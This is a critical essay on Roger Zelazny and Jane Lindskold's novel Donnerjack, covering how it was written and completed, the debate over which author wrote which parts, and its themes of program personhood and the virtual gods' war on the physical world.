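# Donnerjack: Roger Zelazny and Jane Lindskold's novel of programs and gods in a virtual universe

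## How the novel was planned, left unfinished and completed, up to 1997

*Donnerjack* is a science fiction novel that the American writer Roger Zelazny left unfinished when he died in June 1995. Jane Lindskold, a fantasy novelist and his companion, completed it, and Avon published it in August 1997 as a hardback of about 500 pages. The story is set early in the 22nd century in Verité, the physical world, and Virtú, a virtual universe with its own landscapes, inhabitants and gods. People enter Virtú through virtual bodies, for work or holidays. Virtú emerged from the Genesis Scramble, a crash of the world computer network, and has governed itself ever since.

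Killheffer (1998), in *Books*, a review column in *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, gave the fullest plot summary in a magazine of the time. John D'Arcy Donnerjack, an engineer and one of the three men behind Virtú, falls in love there with Ayradyss, not knowing that she is a "proge", a program that lives in Virtú as a person. When she dies, he follows her to Deep Fields, where everything that dies in Virtú ends up. Its ruler, Death, agrees to return her in exchange for a palace and Donnerjack's firstborn child. Donnerjack expects never to have to keep the second promise, because humans and programs can't have children, but Ayradyss returns in the flesh in Verité, the physical world, and bears a son, Jay. Both parents die while Jay is an infant, and robots raise him in the family's Scottish castle. In the rest of the book, Jay has to settle his father's debt while the gods of Virtú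 prepare to invade Verité. According to Kirkus Reviews, Death arranged Jay's birth to stop them.

### Gods and machines in Zelazny's earlier books

Zelazny sold his first story to a science fiction magazine in 1962, while he worked for the Social Security Administration, and he wrote full time from 1969. SF Encyclopedia's *Zelazny, Roger* places him at the head of the American New Wave, the 1960s turn in science fiction from hardware towards psychology and style, and credits him with using myth for this more than any of his colleagues did. A few months before he died, Zelazny told the New Zealand fanzine Phlogiston that he used myth because he had read mythology since childhood and knew too little science when he started out. He set himself to read ten books each in astrophysics, genetics and several other fields, and meanwhile wrote novels based on myths to keep earning money.

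Among earlier books, reviewers most often compare *Donnerjack* with *Lord of Light* (1967), which won a Hugo award. In *Lord of Light*, the crew of a colony ship have machines that move a person's mind into a new body. They keep control of the machines, take the names and roles of the Hindu gods, and rule over the settlers' descendants, who live in poverty and worship them. These gods are people whose claim to divinity rests entirely on their equipment. When a villager reinvents the printing press or the flush toilet, they suppress it. Sam, one of the original crew, turns against the others and revives Buddhism as a weapon.

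*Creatures of Light and Darkness* (1969) is less clear about what its gods are. Egyptian deities fight one another across a desolate galaxy. Meyers, in *Donnerjack by Roger Zelazny*, interprets them as creatures who use mostly fanciful technology to play the parts of gods, while the SF Encyclopedia entry says that Zelazny left them unexplained. *Donnerjack* is closer to this second book. Humans believe the rulers of Virtú are artificial intelligences, while the rulers believe they are the ancient gods of Earth, and the plot is consistent with either view.

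Zelazny had also long been interested in minds joined to machines. In *The Dream Master* (1966), a psychiatrist treats patients by entering their minds and reshaping what he finds there, until he becomes trapped in the mind of a woman whose madness is too intricate for him. The hero of *Coils* (1982), which Zelazny wrote with Fred Saberhagen after Saberhagen proposed a collaboration, can interact with computers. On a short page about *Donnerjack* on her website, Lindskold names *Coils*, *Creatures of Light and Darkness* and the short story "Halfjack" as forerunners of the novel.

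She also writes that Zelazny was interested in cyberpunk, the 1980s movement of stories about hackers and computer networks that William Gibson's *Neuromancer* made famous. But he felt that its writers were exploring the idea of a worldwide network "in a fashion far short of its potential". She doesn't list what he thought they had missed, but her next sentences suggest an answer. In *Donnerjack* he took the blending of human and computer further and mixed it with legend, so that Orpheus and Tarzan come to life inside the network. Unlike Gibson's hackers, who mostly go into cyberspace to steal something, Donnerjack goes into Virtú and falls in love with someone who was born there.

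Zelazny told Phlogiston that he was writing a "non-cyberpunk world datanet story" set in the 22nd century, and that it was very different from anything he had seen. He evidently wanted people to notice its distance from cyberpunk. He didn't give a title, but the description fits *Donnerjack* and no other book of his. He was still writing on a portable typewriter on his lap, and thought he might switch to a word processor in a year or two.

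### Three books and an outline

Zelazny planned a trilogy. Lindskold described it in *Roger Zelazny*, a critical study she wrote while he was alive. According to the passage quoted in Green Man Review's *Roger Zelazny and Jane Lindskold’s Donnerjack*, he had begun three books, tentatively titled *Donnerjack, of Virtú*, *The Gods of Virtú* and *Virtú, Virtú*, which would be his longest novels since *Lord of Light*. The review dates the study to 1995, but SF Encyclopedia's *Lindskold, Jane* gives 1993, which would mean that Zelazny had started at least two years before his death. That agrees with Lindskold's recollection that the novel had been in progress for several years.

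Zelazny created several of the characters in *Donnerjack* before he planned the novel. He had invented them for role-playing games with George R. R. Martin and other friends, Christopher Kovacs told Ward (2018) in *Interview with Dr. Christopher S. Kovacs and Warren Lapine*. Kovacs, a Canadian professor of medicine, wrote a literary biography of Zelazny and helped to edit his collected stories.

He also left a handwritten outline, *Donnerjack, of Virtù: A Fable for the Machine Age*, which the New England Science Fiction Association's press published in 2009 in *The Road To Amber*, the last volume of his collected stories. In a comment on Where There Had Been Darkness' *Roger Zelazny Book Review* (2011), a blog post about the novel, Kovacs wrote that as a physician he was used to dreadful handwriting, but that Zelazny's manuscripts were probably the hardest he had deciphered. They took him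 many hours over two years, with help. Zelazny's letters were legible, so Kovacs concluded that he wrote the outlines only for himself.

The outline starts on page 593 of the volume and the next item starts on page 601, so it fills at most eight printed pages. That is short for a plan of three long novels, and it left whoever finished the story a great deal to invent. Kovacs says that the outline runs well past the death of John Donnerjack, because the planned trilogy centred on his son, the Donnerjack of the title. The blogger, who had read both the outline and the novel, says that Zelazny's story "would have been somewhat different" but doesn't explain how. The only difference that can be measured is that the plan was for three books and only one was published.

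Lindskold writes that "Roger never made outlines" on her web page about *Lord Demon*, the other Zelazny novel she completed. As a general statement this is wrong. *The Road to Amber* prints his outlines for *Donnerjack* and three other projects (*Sandow's Shadow*, *Shadowland* and *Dysonized Biologicals*), and Zelazny told Phlogiston that he had offered to outline his comic novels with Robert Sheckley, having learned how from Saberhagen. Lindskold may have meant only *Lord Demon*, or she may not have counted a few scrawled pages that he never meant to show anyone. On her *Donnerjack* page she doesn't mention an outline either, and says she drew on her long conversations with Zelazny. So it is uncertain how much the outline guided her, and some of the differences between it and the book may come from things he told her later.

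### How Lindskold finished it

Zelazny died in Santa Fe on June 14, 1995, aged 58, of liver failure brought on by cancer. He had told only his family and a few close friends that he was ill. In the death notice that Green Man Review reprints, Martin said that Zelazny was writing until a few days before he died and was hard at work on *Donnerjack*, which excited him a great deal.

Lindskold was an obvious person to finish the novel. She first wrote to Zelazny as a fan while teaching at a college in Virginia, and he replied, which by his account he never did with fan letters. Her study of his work came later. By 1995 they lived together, shared an office and had designed a computer game, *Chronomaster*. The Green Man reviewer guessed that Zelazny had wanted her to finish the novel. William Sanders, a novelist who knew them both, was certain that Zelazny had asked her to finish it as a full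 collaborator.

Zelazny had himself recently completed a dead writer's novel. Alfred Bester left 92 pages of *Psychoshop*, about four of them missing, and broke off in the middle of a sentence. Zelazny completed the sentence and continued from there. According to Sanders, Lindskold intervened much more in *Donnerjack*. She took Zelazny's opening chapters apart and spread the pieces through the book, rewrote some passages completely and cut what didn't work. Many readers have assumed instead that his pages come first and hers follow. Sanders says she acted as "a genuine collaborator, not just a posthumous amanuensis".

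Kovacs told Ward that Lindskold compressed the storyline of the trilogy into a single novel, so one book had to cover the courtship of John and Ayradyss, Jay's upbringing and the war with the gods. That probably explains some of the crowding that reviewers complained about.

### Who wrote what

Some readers have believed for years that Zelazny wrote the first part of the book and Lindskold wrote the rest. The Science Fiction Review's *Donnerjack by Roger Zelazny and Jane Lindskold* found fans on Amazon telling people to read only the first third. It's easy to see why readers divide the book there, since John Donnerjack dies, the hero changes, years pass, and many readers think the prose changes too.

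Kovacs answered the claim while he was researching the collected edition, after a member of a science fiction forum repeated it in the thread *Favourite Zelazny novels and short stories*. He thought it was wrong because the outline and complete sections of the novel in Zelazny's handwriting go far beyond the father's death, and because Sanders had described how Lindskold cut up the opening and redistributed it. Kovacs estimated that Zelazny wrote about a third of the finished text, mostly in the first half of the book, but not all of the first third.

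The handwritten sections are the strongest of the three pieces of evidence, because finished scenes in Zelazny's hand from later in the story rule out a clean change of author at John's death. The outline proves only that Zelazny knew where the story was going, and Sanders was a friend giving his account of how the work was done. A third of 502 pages is around 170, which looks low compared with the "few hundred pages" that Green Man Review says Zelazny had written. Both figures could be right, since manuscript pages usually hold fewer words than printed ones and Lindskold discarded some of what he left.

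Readers who hear a change of voice may still be right. The forum member, once corrected, fell back on the milder claim that Zelazny sounds stronger and clearer early on, which is to be expected because most of his material is in the first half. Assigning particular scenes to one writer is harder to justify. One commenter at Where There Had Been Darkness blamed Lindskold for characters who joke and smile at the wrong moments, then admitted that the only evidence she wrote those passages was that they seemed out of place in a Zelazny novel. Lindskold could settle the question, but she has declined to say where she took over, and some of those who asked were rude about it. Kovacs asked her many other questions but not that one, because he doubts it has an answer. He is probably right, given how much was cut and rewritten, so it is safest to credit the book's ideas about gods or programs to the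 novel rather than to either writer.

### Not quite the last novel

Zelazny was working on *Donnerjack* in his final weeks, but he left a second manuscript unfinished as well, as Publishers Weekly's *Lord Demon* notes. Lindskold also completed that book, a fantasy about an exiled demon that draws on Chinese legend, and it came out in August 1999. Rambles' *Roger Zelazny & Jane Linskold, Donnerjack* therefore calls *Donnerjack* the "penultimate novel". This is closer than calling it his last, as people sometimes do, though *Psychoshop* appeared between the two in 1998. *Lord Demon* was itself no longer his last published novel after 2009, when Hard Case Crime published *The Dead Man's Brother*, which Zelazny had written in 1971.

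## How Virtú's programs live, love and die

Nobody in the novel designed Virtú in its present form. The Science Fiction Review likens the Genesis Scramble, the network crash that produced Virtú, to an electronic Big Bang, after which several hierarchies of artificial intelligence developed without humans programming them in detail. According to Meyers, the novel's computers are no longer digital but "field-oriented", and the crash somehow allows the network to create its own spaces, outside its programmers' control, where strange creatures evolve and form ecologies. He warns programmers and engineers that they will have to suspend disbelief in more than a few passages.

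Reviewers disagree about whether Virtú existed before the crash. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Donnerjack*, the crash created Virtú, a hundred years before the story starts. Daryl, a Goodreads reviewer (2021), says that Virtú already existed, went through the crash and came back not quite the same. If John D'Arcy Donnerjack, one of Virtú's three founders, was at work before the crash, he is well over a hundred when he becomes a father, and no reviewer mentions that. More likely he arrived later and worked on a world that was already there. The phrase "created -- or salvaged" in the Rambles review leaves room for this, and in the publisher's blurb he only helps to shape Virtú's landscape.

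People in Verité believe that they made Virtú, but the Virtuans dispute this. Some characters hold that Virtú existed before Verité and that its supposed creators only discovered it. They have some evidence, since Virtú contains dreams, nightmares and gods that nobody remembers programming. One theory in the book is that Virtú is the seat of the collective unconscious, Carl Jung's term for the images and myths that all humans share. Hristo Blazhev, a Bulgarian reader (2024), picks out phrases that describe Virtú both as the greatest work of the human race and as a gateway to the collective unconscious. Both descriptions could be true if people built the gateway but not the collective unconscious itself.

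The novel never settles whether humans built Virtú or found it. If they built it, they can plausibly claim to own it and take holidays there without intruding on anyone, but if they found it, they have been holidaying in someone else's country without permission for a century.

Most visitors don't seem troubled by this. They use Virtú for data storage and bookkeeping as well as for pleasure. Tourism has moved there almost entirely, and a fair share of the jobs in Verité involve keeping virtual businesses running. A traveller lies in a special seat where force fields provide physical feedback and tubes supply food, so a visit can last for weeks. People who can't walk or see in Verité can do both in Virtú. Visitors can look like themselves or choose almost any other appearance, so nobody can tell by looking whether a stranger is a tourist or a native.

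### Proges, genii loci and aions

Virtú's natives are programs, called proges, which can be people or animals. Readers mention a talking monkey, a tribe of violent ape-men and an old and powerful elephant. Some proges have run away to the wild parts of Virtú, and Meyers thought their stories were among the most enchanting in the book.

Places in Virtú have minds as well. Each has a *genius loci*, the Roman term for the guardian spirit of a place. In Virtú this spirit is a program that lives in the place and, according to Blazhev, is all-powerful within its borders. The land may also be the program's body. Above these spirits are the aions, or governing programs. The goddess Earthma is the aion of all aions, which *Where There Had Been Darkness* explains as the base program for every locus, or place.

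The blogger admired how Zelazny and Lindskold blend the mythic with the mechanical and never forget that Virtú is artificial. One of his examples comes from a conversation about ailments, in which Ambry, a wandering piper and a native of Virtú, remarks that "reproduction proges are as old as the first simple copy programs." Programs' ability to have children therefore goes back to a computer's ability to copy a file. By the time of the story, copying has become much more like biology, and programs fall in love, reproduce, age and die.

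If copying programs is so old and so simple, it's odd that Donnerjack, the best engineer in either world, has no copy of Ayradyss, the woman he loves. No reviewer raises this problem or mentions a backup, and the story wouldn't work if he had one. Perhaps proges have become too complex to copy, or perhaps a copy would be somebody else. Either would mean that Ayradyss could be lost, which would make her more like a human being and less like software. The novel may well explain somewhere why he has no copy.

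### Deep Fields and the rule about memory

Green Man Review quotes a passage in which Death crosses a meadow of "blackest grass" in Deep Fields, the realm of Virtú's dead, and black poppies sway as his cloak goes by. The publisher's blurb adds perpetual twilight and detritus. According to Dan, another Goodreads reader (2007), Death makes a hound out of deleted files, old bulletin boards, wire and fragments of data to find Donnerjack's son. If he gathers these materials in Deep Fields, then the realm holds the network's discarded data as well as its dead.

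But a proge who has died still exists in some form. According to Where There Had Been Darkness, the only source for this rule, someone who wants to destroy a proge must either obliterate it completely or create a new memory powerful enough to overwrite the old one. Similarly, when a user deletes a file on a real computer, the machine usually just marks the space as free, and a technician can often recover the file until other data overwrite it. The novel seems to have based its afterlife for proges on this fact about disks.

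The rule also means that overwriting a living proge's memory destroys the proge, even though something presumably remains that walks, talks and looks the same. So a proge must be its memory, or at least depend on it, and can't simply be its body or its position in the system. John Locke made a similar argument about humans in the 17th century, that someone is the same person as an earlier one as far as they remember that earlier life. In Virtú, an enemy could kill a proge by replacing its memories.

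### Ayradyss and the bargain

When Donnerjack courted Ayradyss, he presumably mistook her for another visitor, which was easy to do because visitors to Virtú choose their bodies. She died without warning.

In return for her, Death wanted Donnerjack to design a palace of bones, which was the kind of work he was good at. Death also demanded the couple's firstborn. According to the blog Visions of Paradise (2009), Donnerjack scoffed at this because no union between the two worlds had ever produced a child. He assumed that what had never happened was impossible. He might also have wondered why Death, who had presumably seen many couples, would ask for a child who couldn't exist.

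Reviewers differ on what Donnerjack expected from his bargain with Death. Green Man Review says that he persuaded Death to make Ayradyss a true woman of Verité, and Visions of Paradise also has him bargaining to bring her there. In Kirkus Reviews's account, he is astounded when she turns up in the physical world. Kirkus's version makes more sense of the bargain, because Donnerjack assumed that Ayradyss couldn't get pregnant. That was reasonable if he expected her back as a proge in Virtú, where he had always met her, but very foolish if he had just arranged for her to become a flesh-and-blood woman. The Science Fiction Review also treats the crossing as unplanned, though it adds that even afterwards the couple didn't consider that they might have a child.

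Death reassembled Ayradyss from her fragmented code, but she didn't seem to fully remember what she had been. He told Donnerjack to lead her along a path and promised that she would be whole at the end of it. This is the part of the story closest to Orpheus, who loses Eurydice for good on the way up from the underworld because he looks back at her. But Donnerjack and Ayradyss reached the end of the path together and came out in Verité, where she had a body.

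### Is she the same woman?

By the book's own rule, the Ayradyss who left Deep Fields is probably the one who died. Nobody had obliterated her, since Death had fragments to work with, and there is no mention of a new memory overwriting the old ones. She had lost some of her past, but so have people with amnesia, and their families usually still consider them the same people. Death remade Ayradyss from her own fragments, whereas he made the hound from scraps of many things, so it is a new creature with no earlier life to resume.

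The bargain also depends on whether the rebuilt Ayradyss is the original, because Death can claim the child only if he has delivered the woman he promised. Once a baby was on the way, Donnerjack was desperate for a reason to refuse Death, and he would have had an excellent one if she were a replica. No reviewer reports that he tried this argument. He seems never to have doubted that she was his Ayradyss, and Death evidently agreed.

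There are reasons to be less sure. The answer depends partly on how much Ayradyss had forgotten and whether it came back, and The Science Fiction Review says only that the path was supposed to make her whole. It also depends on what Death put in the gaps. He builds dogs out of bulletin boards, so he could certainly have patched her with material from elsewhere. If he did, part of her was new, and at some point enough new material would amount to overwriting her. The publisher's blurb says that Donnerjack hoped to build "a sanctuary and a self" for Ayradyss in Verité, which suggests that she arrived without a complete self.

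Ayradyss's new body raises a different problem, because the rule about memory applies to programs and after the path she is no longer one. For her to be the same person, whatever made her Ayradyss must be able to exist in both code and a brain. The novel assumes this, and none of the reviewers asks how it works. It's a large assumption, though anyone who thinks a person consists of memories already accepts most of it.

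### Jay, and a mother who stays

Ayradyss dies at least three times, first as a program, then as a woman soon after her son Jay's birth, and finally in whatever form she took after that. Kirkus says the second death was permanent, which can't be quite right. Dan describes an early chapter in which a mother becomes a banshee, the wailing spirit of Celtic legend, to protect her son from Death. She must be Ayradyss, since Jay is the child Death has come for. According to Where There Had Been Darkness, the adult Jay later watches his mother and a childhood playmate kill each other.

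Furious at losing her again, Donnerjack challenged Death, fought him to a draw and won a reprieve for the baby, Jay, before dying himself. A robot called Dack took charge of the orphan, with help from the resident ghosts, in the castle Donnerjack had built on the site of his ancestral home. Jay entered Virtú for lessons through the Stage, an installation inside the castle, and there was another way in through the caves underneath. He hardly needed either, as Meyers says he can move between the two worlds at will. Only Jay, and possibly Alice Hazzard, seems to have been at home in both from birth.

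### The other impossible child

Lydia Hazzard, a young woman from Verité, took a holiday in Virtú before starting college. There she fell in love with Ambry, the piper, whose full name is Wolfer Martin D'Ambry, and became pregnant. Visions of Paradise describes him as either one of Virtú's gods or a legendary figure who has grown godlike. According to Rambles, Lydia spent the pregnancy in a "transfer coma", which presumably means that her body lay unconscious in Verité while her mind remained in Virtú, and she woke just in time to give birth to a daughter, Alice.

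Alice's birth is harder to explain than Jay's. Ayradyss had a human body when she conceived, so if we accept that she could cross into Verité, Jay could have been conceived in the usual way. Ambry had no body in Verité. Lydia's body lay in a seat and conceived Alice because of something that happened to Lydia in Virtú. Nobody explains where the other half of Alice's chromosomes came from.

The two births together undermine Donnerjack's assumption more than either would alone. A single child could be a trick of Death's, as Jay apparently was, but Alice was born to a different couple who had made no known bargain. If natives of Virtú can have children with humans in two such different ways, Verité's engineers were wrong about where the border between programs and people lies. Biologists have often tested whether two animals belong to one species by whether they can produce offspring together,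 and by that crude standard Ayradyss, Ambry, John and Lydia are all the same kind of creature.

### Whether the proges are persons

In the reviewers' accounts, the novel makes the case that proges are people through what happens to them, without anyone arguing it. Donnerjack's mistake is the most persuasive part. He knew more about Virtú than almost anyone and spent enough time with Ayradyss to fall in love with her, yet he didn't notice that she was a program. He had judged her to be a person before he had any theory to defend, and when he learned the truth, he still went to the land of the dead for her.

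It is less clear what Donnerjack's love proves about Ayradyss herself, because people fall in love with all sorts of things, and a program could behave exactly like a woman in love without feeling anything. She also has no say in the part of the story that concerns her most. While she is dead, Donnerjack and Death agree on her return and on the fate of a child who would be as much hers as Donnerjack's. No reviewer describes what she thought when she found out.

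The best evidence that she has experiences comes later, when she turns herself into a banshee to keep her son Jay from Death. Nobody wrote her to do that, and Jay is the only person in Verité who gains by it. A sceptic could still call it behaviour without experience, but would then need a reason not to say the same about Lydia, who also loved someone across the border and had his child. The reader knows about both characters' inner lives in the same way, by reading the novel's account of them.

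The mortality of proges adds to the case, though the novel is inconsistent about how much their deaths matter. Donnerjack's grief for Ayradyss drives the first part of the book. But when Jay gets drunk after seeing her die for the last time, Alice, whose own father is a Virtuan, tells him to stop sulking. The blogger at Where There Had Been Darkness was indignant: "It's called mourning! Jesus." He saw the loss of a former program as a bereavement, which the book seemed to rush past.

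Meyers's more general complaint is that the novel never develops its artificial intelligences into interesting characters, though he thought they were its most promising element. If he's right, this weakens the case for personhood, because a story can only persuade readers that programs are people by showing them programs who are people. The Rambles reviewer disagrees, and found that almost every character becomes "a fully formed person" while also resembling an archetype. Scott, a Goodreads reader (2018), is closer to Meyers, and found a lot of philosophy hinted at but none of it developed.

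Meyers was probably thinking mainly of the gods. He uses "Artificial Intelligences" for the Babylonian deities who plan the invasion, but calls Ayradyss "a virtual woman". His praise for the runaway programs suggests that he found some of Virtú's people worth reading about. So the complaint is stronger against Virtú's rulers than against its ordinary inhabitants. It does apply to Ayradyss in one respect, because the argument depends on her more than on any other proge, and she is dead or a ghost for most of a 500-page book.

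Humans can enter Virtú whenever they like, but its self-aware programs can't visit Verité. Publishers Weekly says that the more powerful programs deeply resent this. Daryl attributes the resentment to the residents in general, who think they should be able to cross and have been working on ways to do it. None of the reviewers mentions legal rights, a court that hears proges' complaints, a law about deleting them, or a human campaign on their behalf, though any of these could be in the novel.

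Resentment is good evidence of a mind, in some ways better than love. A company might build a program to be lovable because customers would pay for that, but no customer wants a holiday resort whose programs resent the guests. To resent the border with Verité, a program must also have a view about what it is owed and notice that it isn't getting it. The complaint is fair, at least as the ordinary residents might put it, but the programs with the power to act on it are the gods, who want to rule Verité and not just visit.

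## Virtú's gods, their church and their war on the physical world

The gods of Virtú take about twenty years to get from gathering their forces to open war, and in that time Jay Donnerjack loses his parents and grows up. Many novelists mention that gods move slowly but don't show it. The blogger at Where There Had Been Darkness was pleased that Donnerjack does show it, which is possible only because the story spans a generation.

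The gods live on Mount Meru, which in Hindu and Buddhist cosmology is the mountain at the centre of the world. In the novel it stands at the centre of Virtú. According to Blazhev, an eccentric mathematics builds and protects the mountain. Many minor gods live there, but three outrank the rest.

### Skyga, Earthma and Seaga

Each of the three gods has a function in the system. Skyga oversees the general power of its structure, which seems to mean whatever holds Virtú together and keeps it running. Earthma is the base program for all the genii loci, so the spirits of Virtú's places presumably all derive from her. Seaga rules what the blogger calls the "vast tidal masses of data" and appears as a cuttlefish "as blue as a jazz musician's soul".

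These functions make the gods difficult to fight. If Earthma really underlies every genius loci, destroying her might also destroy every place in Virtú. No reviewer says whether Jay's side worried about this.

Death controls what happens to programs and data when they end. None of the three has this power, and Earthma wants it.

### What the gods are

People in Verité think the gods are artificial intelligences. According to Meyers, the gods believe that they are the original gods of Earth and that the creation of Virtú merely revived them.

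There are good reasons to accept the human account. The Science Fiction Review describes hierarchies of AI developing out of the Genesis Scramble, and the gods could be the AIs at the top. They also perform functions that a network would need even if nobody had ever prayed to it. Their belief that they are ancient is weak evidence against this account, because a program that formed out of the world's computer network would have had access to translations of the Babylonian tablets and could have mistaken them for its own memories.

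On the other side, a network crash doesn't explain why Virtú filled up with figures from myth. If Virtú opens onto the collective unconscious, as some characters think, the gods could have been there all along. A proge also seems to be more or less what it remembers, so a program with the real memories of a Babylonian god would have a fair claim to be that god, whatever it was running on.

Like Virtú, Babylonian mythology divided the world among gods of the sky, the earth and the waters (Anu, Enlil and Ea), but Virtú's three live on an Indian mountain, and Earthma's child has a Greek name. This mixture might come from a network that had mixed up the contents of its encyclopedias, or from very old powers whom different peoples had known by different names.

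A god could settle the matter by revealing something about ancient Babylon that no text recorded and that archaeologists later dug up. No reviewer mentions such a test. David Kopaska-Merkel, a Goodreads reader (2018), lists "resurrected or re-created gods" among the book's attractions, and nobody else seems to have found a passage that decides between the two. The publisher's blurb describes a computer system attacking the reality that constructed it, which supports the human side, but a blurb isn't good evidence on a question the novel leaves open.

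Whether the gods are right about their origins might make little difference to the people they conquer, but it would change what kind of war this is. If they are right, they are returning to a world where people worshipped them thousands of years before computers. Otherwise, they are trying to conquer a place they have never been.

### The Church of Elish

The Church of Elish worships the gods of Virtú as the gods of ancient Sumer and Babylon. Its name presumably comes from the *Enuma Elish*, the Babylonian creation epic, in which gods go to war and the winner becomes their king. According to Rambles, it is the fastest-growing religion in Verité and is rumoured to have begun in Virtú. Daryl states as fact that Virtuans started it. The publisher's blurb says the new religion is sweeping through Virtú and only threatening to spill into Verité, which probably describes an earlier point in the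 story.

The church promises that its gods will appear in person, which most religions don't promise, or at least not soon. This must sound more believable to people who have spent their holidays in a world full of strange beings. But believers could be badly wrong to look forward to the gods' arrival, even if the gods exist and are on their way. These gods were never known for gentleness or compassion, and the promise begins to worry some people inside the church as well as outside it.

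Meyers assumes that lawyers and marketing people told Zelazny and Lindskold to choose Babylonian gods because hardly anyone could take offence. He gives no evidence for this, and Zelazny had already written about tyrants posing as Hindu gods in *Lord of Light*, even though Hinduism had hundreds of millions of followers. A dead religion also suits the plot, because it has no priests left who could tell the gods of Virtú that they are impostors.

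Two people investigate the church: Link, a reporter, and Drum, a private investigator. According to the review at Visions of Paradise, Link learns that the gods are plotting to "cross over" into Verité to rule a second universe. The review doesn't mention Alice Hazzard, the daughter of Lydia and Ambry, but she is almost certainly Link. Where There Had Been Darkness describes Alice as an accomplished muckraker at sixteen, whose pseudonym comes from Lincoln Steffens, an American journalist who exposed corruption in city governments. "Link" is an obvious short form of Lincoln, and in a passage quoted by a commenter on the blog, Alice jokes with her mother about Drum. If so, the reporter who uncovers the gods' plan is also one of the two people with a parent from each universe.

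The church is useful to the gods because they have never held territory in Verité. By the time they discover a way through, Meyers says, "a cadre of true believers already awaits them". These believers have bodies, homes and presumably money, which an invader from a computer network would lack. Todd Martin, a Goodreads reader (2012), complains of "religious fanatics with telekinesis". He doesn't say which religion or which world, but if he means members of the church in Verité, some of Virtú's magic got there before the gods did. Skyga, Earthma and Seaga probably wanted the church for its supporters in Verité, since no reviewer reports that they live on their worshippers' belief, as gods do in some fantasy novels.

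### Death's office and Earthma's child

Death also has a function in the system. In a speech the blogger quotes, he calls himself the "overseer of entropy" and says that if someone took him apart, the forces of the universe would put him back together somewhere, because "I am necessary to the proper functioning of things." This makes sense for a computer system, because a network that never cleared anything away would eventually fill up. The blogger compares him to the Greek Hades, who was dark and unpitying but fundamentally just, and who mostly kept to himself.

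Virtú must always have a Death, but it need not be the same one, so Earthma wants her child, Antaeus, to seize Death's cowl and, with it, his position. The blogger compares this to Neil Gaiman's comic *The Sandman*, in which there must always be a Dream, but one Dream can die and another take over.

This doesn't fit easily with Death's speech, since he says that he would return. He may be bluffing, or perhaps the universe rebuilds its overseer only when the position is empty, in which case Antaeus could keep the old Death away by occupying it. Ruling Deep Fields would be worth twenty years of preparation, because Death was able to give Ayradyss back, and whoever replaced him could presumably return dead soldiers too.

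Death realises early on that someone is moving against him. In the passage that opens Green Man Review's article, he tells his companion Dubhe that someone has begun a game, and that he will respond to their opening "as none might expect". Kirkus Reviews explains that his response is to arrange for Jay to be born, which is why he asks Donnerjack for a child who supposedly can't exist.

The blogger liked that Death has only a general idea of the kind of enemy he will face, and so recruits an agent "who can act in ways he cannot" instead of making detailed plans. Most obviously, Jay can cross between the worlds whenever he likes. The plan also suggests that Death gave up little when he granted the baby a reprieve after his fight with Donnerjack ended in a draw. A baby was no use to him yet, and he could wait; near the start of the book he says that "all patience is but an imitation of my ways".

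Death may have taken Ayradyss to bring about the bargain and so get Jay. She first died without warning, and if she had lived there would have been no bargain and no Jay. None of the reviewers says that Death planned this, but he had a motive. If he did plan it, he defended himself against the gods by killing a woman who had nothing to do with the quarrel, and "fundamentally just" is too kind a description of him.

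### How the war ends

As a young man, Jay becomes curious about his own life and goes to Death, intending to give himself up in exchange for information. There he learns that the gods threaten Death too. He keeps his father's bargain, and Death becomes an ally.

Publishers Weekly describes the war as one between the two universes, while Visions of Paradise describes it as one between deities in Virtú. Both are probably right, since the three great gods plot together against Verité and Earthma has her own scheme against Death. The one reader who describes a defeat calls the losing side "Earthma's army".

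That reader, a commenter at Where There Had Been Darkness, gives most of the surviving detail about the last part of the book. Skyga carries off Ambry, the piper, around page 394. Later Death helps Jay's companions and says he owes them for their help in Deep Fields. The commenter didn't find this gratitude believable, because Death had earlier told Donnerjack, more or less, that the world isn't fair. Then the power of song defeats Earthma's army.

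No other reviewer mentions the song, and the commenter wasn't sure what to make of it. The rules of Virtú may allow for it, though it sounds arbitrary. Overwriting a proge's memory destroys it, and a song could perhaps do that. Greek myth has a precedent in Orpheus, who saved the Argonauts by drowning out the Sirens with his music. The song might also explain why Skyga wanted a piper out of the way. This is guesswork, and the novel may give a different reason.

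The final battles take up roughly the last forty pages. Meyers thought the gods were "far too easily defeated". The criticism is reasonable, because together the gods run Virtú's structure, places and data, and should have been very hard to beat in a war fought there.

It isn't clear from the reviews how close the gods came to winning. Daryl doesn't reveal how far the Virtuans get in crossing over, to avoid spoiling the plot, and Meyers mentions only a "threatening invasion". The reviews also don't cover what happens to the church after its gods lose, or whether ordinary proges ever get to visit Verité.

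Jay's losses are also uncertain. In the scene that drives him to drink, according to Where There Had Been Darkness, "his childhood playmate and his mother murder each other". This seems to mean Jay's mother, Ayradyss, which would explain how badly he takes it. No other reviewer describes the scene, though, and the mother could be the playmate's. In that case, there is no record of a final death for Ayradyss, who may still be haunting the castle as a banshee when the book ends.

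### Gibson's loa and Geraci's holy machines

Green Man Review thought a reference to the loa in *Donnerjack* might be a homage to William Gibson. The loa are Vodou spirits, and they appear in the computer network of Gibson's *Neuromancer* trilogy. In the first book, two artificial intelligences merge and become practically all-knowing within the network. The hacker Case asks the new being whether it is God now. *Hacking the Brainstem*, a 1994 essay on metaphysics in cyberpunk, points out that the being doesn't deny this and replies that it is in touch with others like itself far out in the galaxy. By the sequels, the being has split into several personalities, which take the names of loa such as Papa Legba and reward their worshippers with power and knowledge.

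Gibson's readers know where his gods came from because they met the software before it took the gods' names. In *Donnerjack* the gods are already on their mountain when the story starts, and readers have only the gods' word for what they were before. Gibson's humans also have a safeguard in the Turing Registry, which can shut down any AI that seeks its freedom by using a kill switch wired into the AI's hardware. Nobody in *Donnerjack* mentions such a switch for Virtú, which has governed itself for a century by the time of the story.

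Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992), the essay's main subject, is closer to *Donnerjack* in one way, since it also combines a virtual world with Sumerian myth and a sinister church. Daryl says Zelazny began *Donnerjack* in 1991, so Zelazny may well have had the idea independently.

In *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction*, the historian of religion Geraci (2007) argues that science fiction often gives intelligent machines the traits of the holy. He discusses films and the fiction of Asimov, Dick and Gibson, but not *Donnerjack*. He takes his definition of the holy from the German theologian Rudolf Otto, who wrote in 1917 that people who encounter the divine are terrified by something overwhelming and completely unlike themselves, yet drawn to it because it offers salvation. Geraci finds the same mixture in stories where robots and AIs promise an easier life but threaten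 to enslave or replace the people who enjoy it. He adds that the promise never quite outweighs the threat in these stories.

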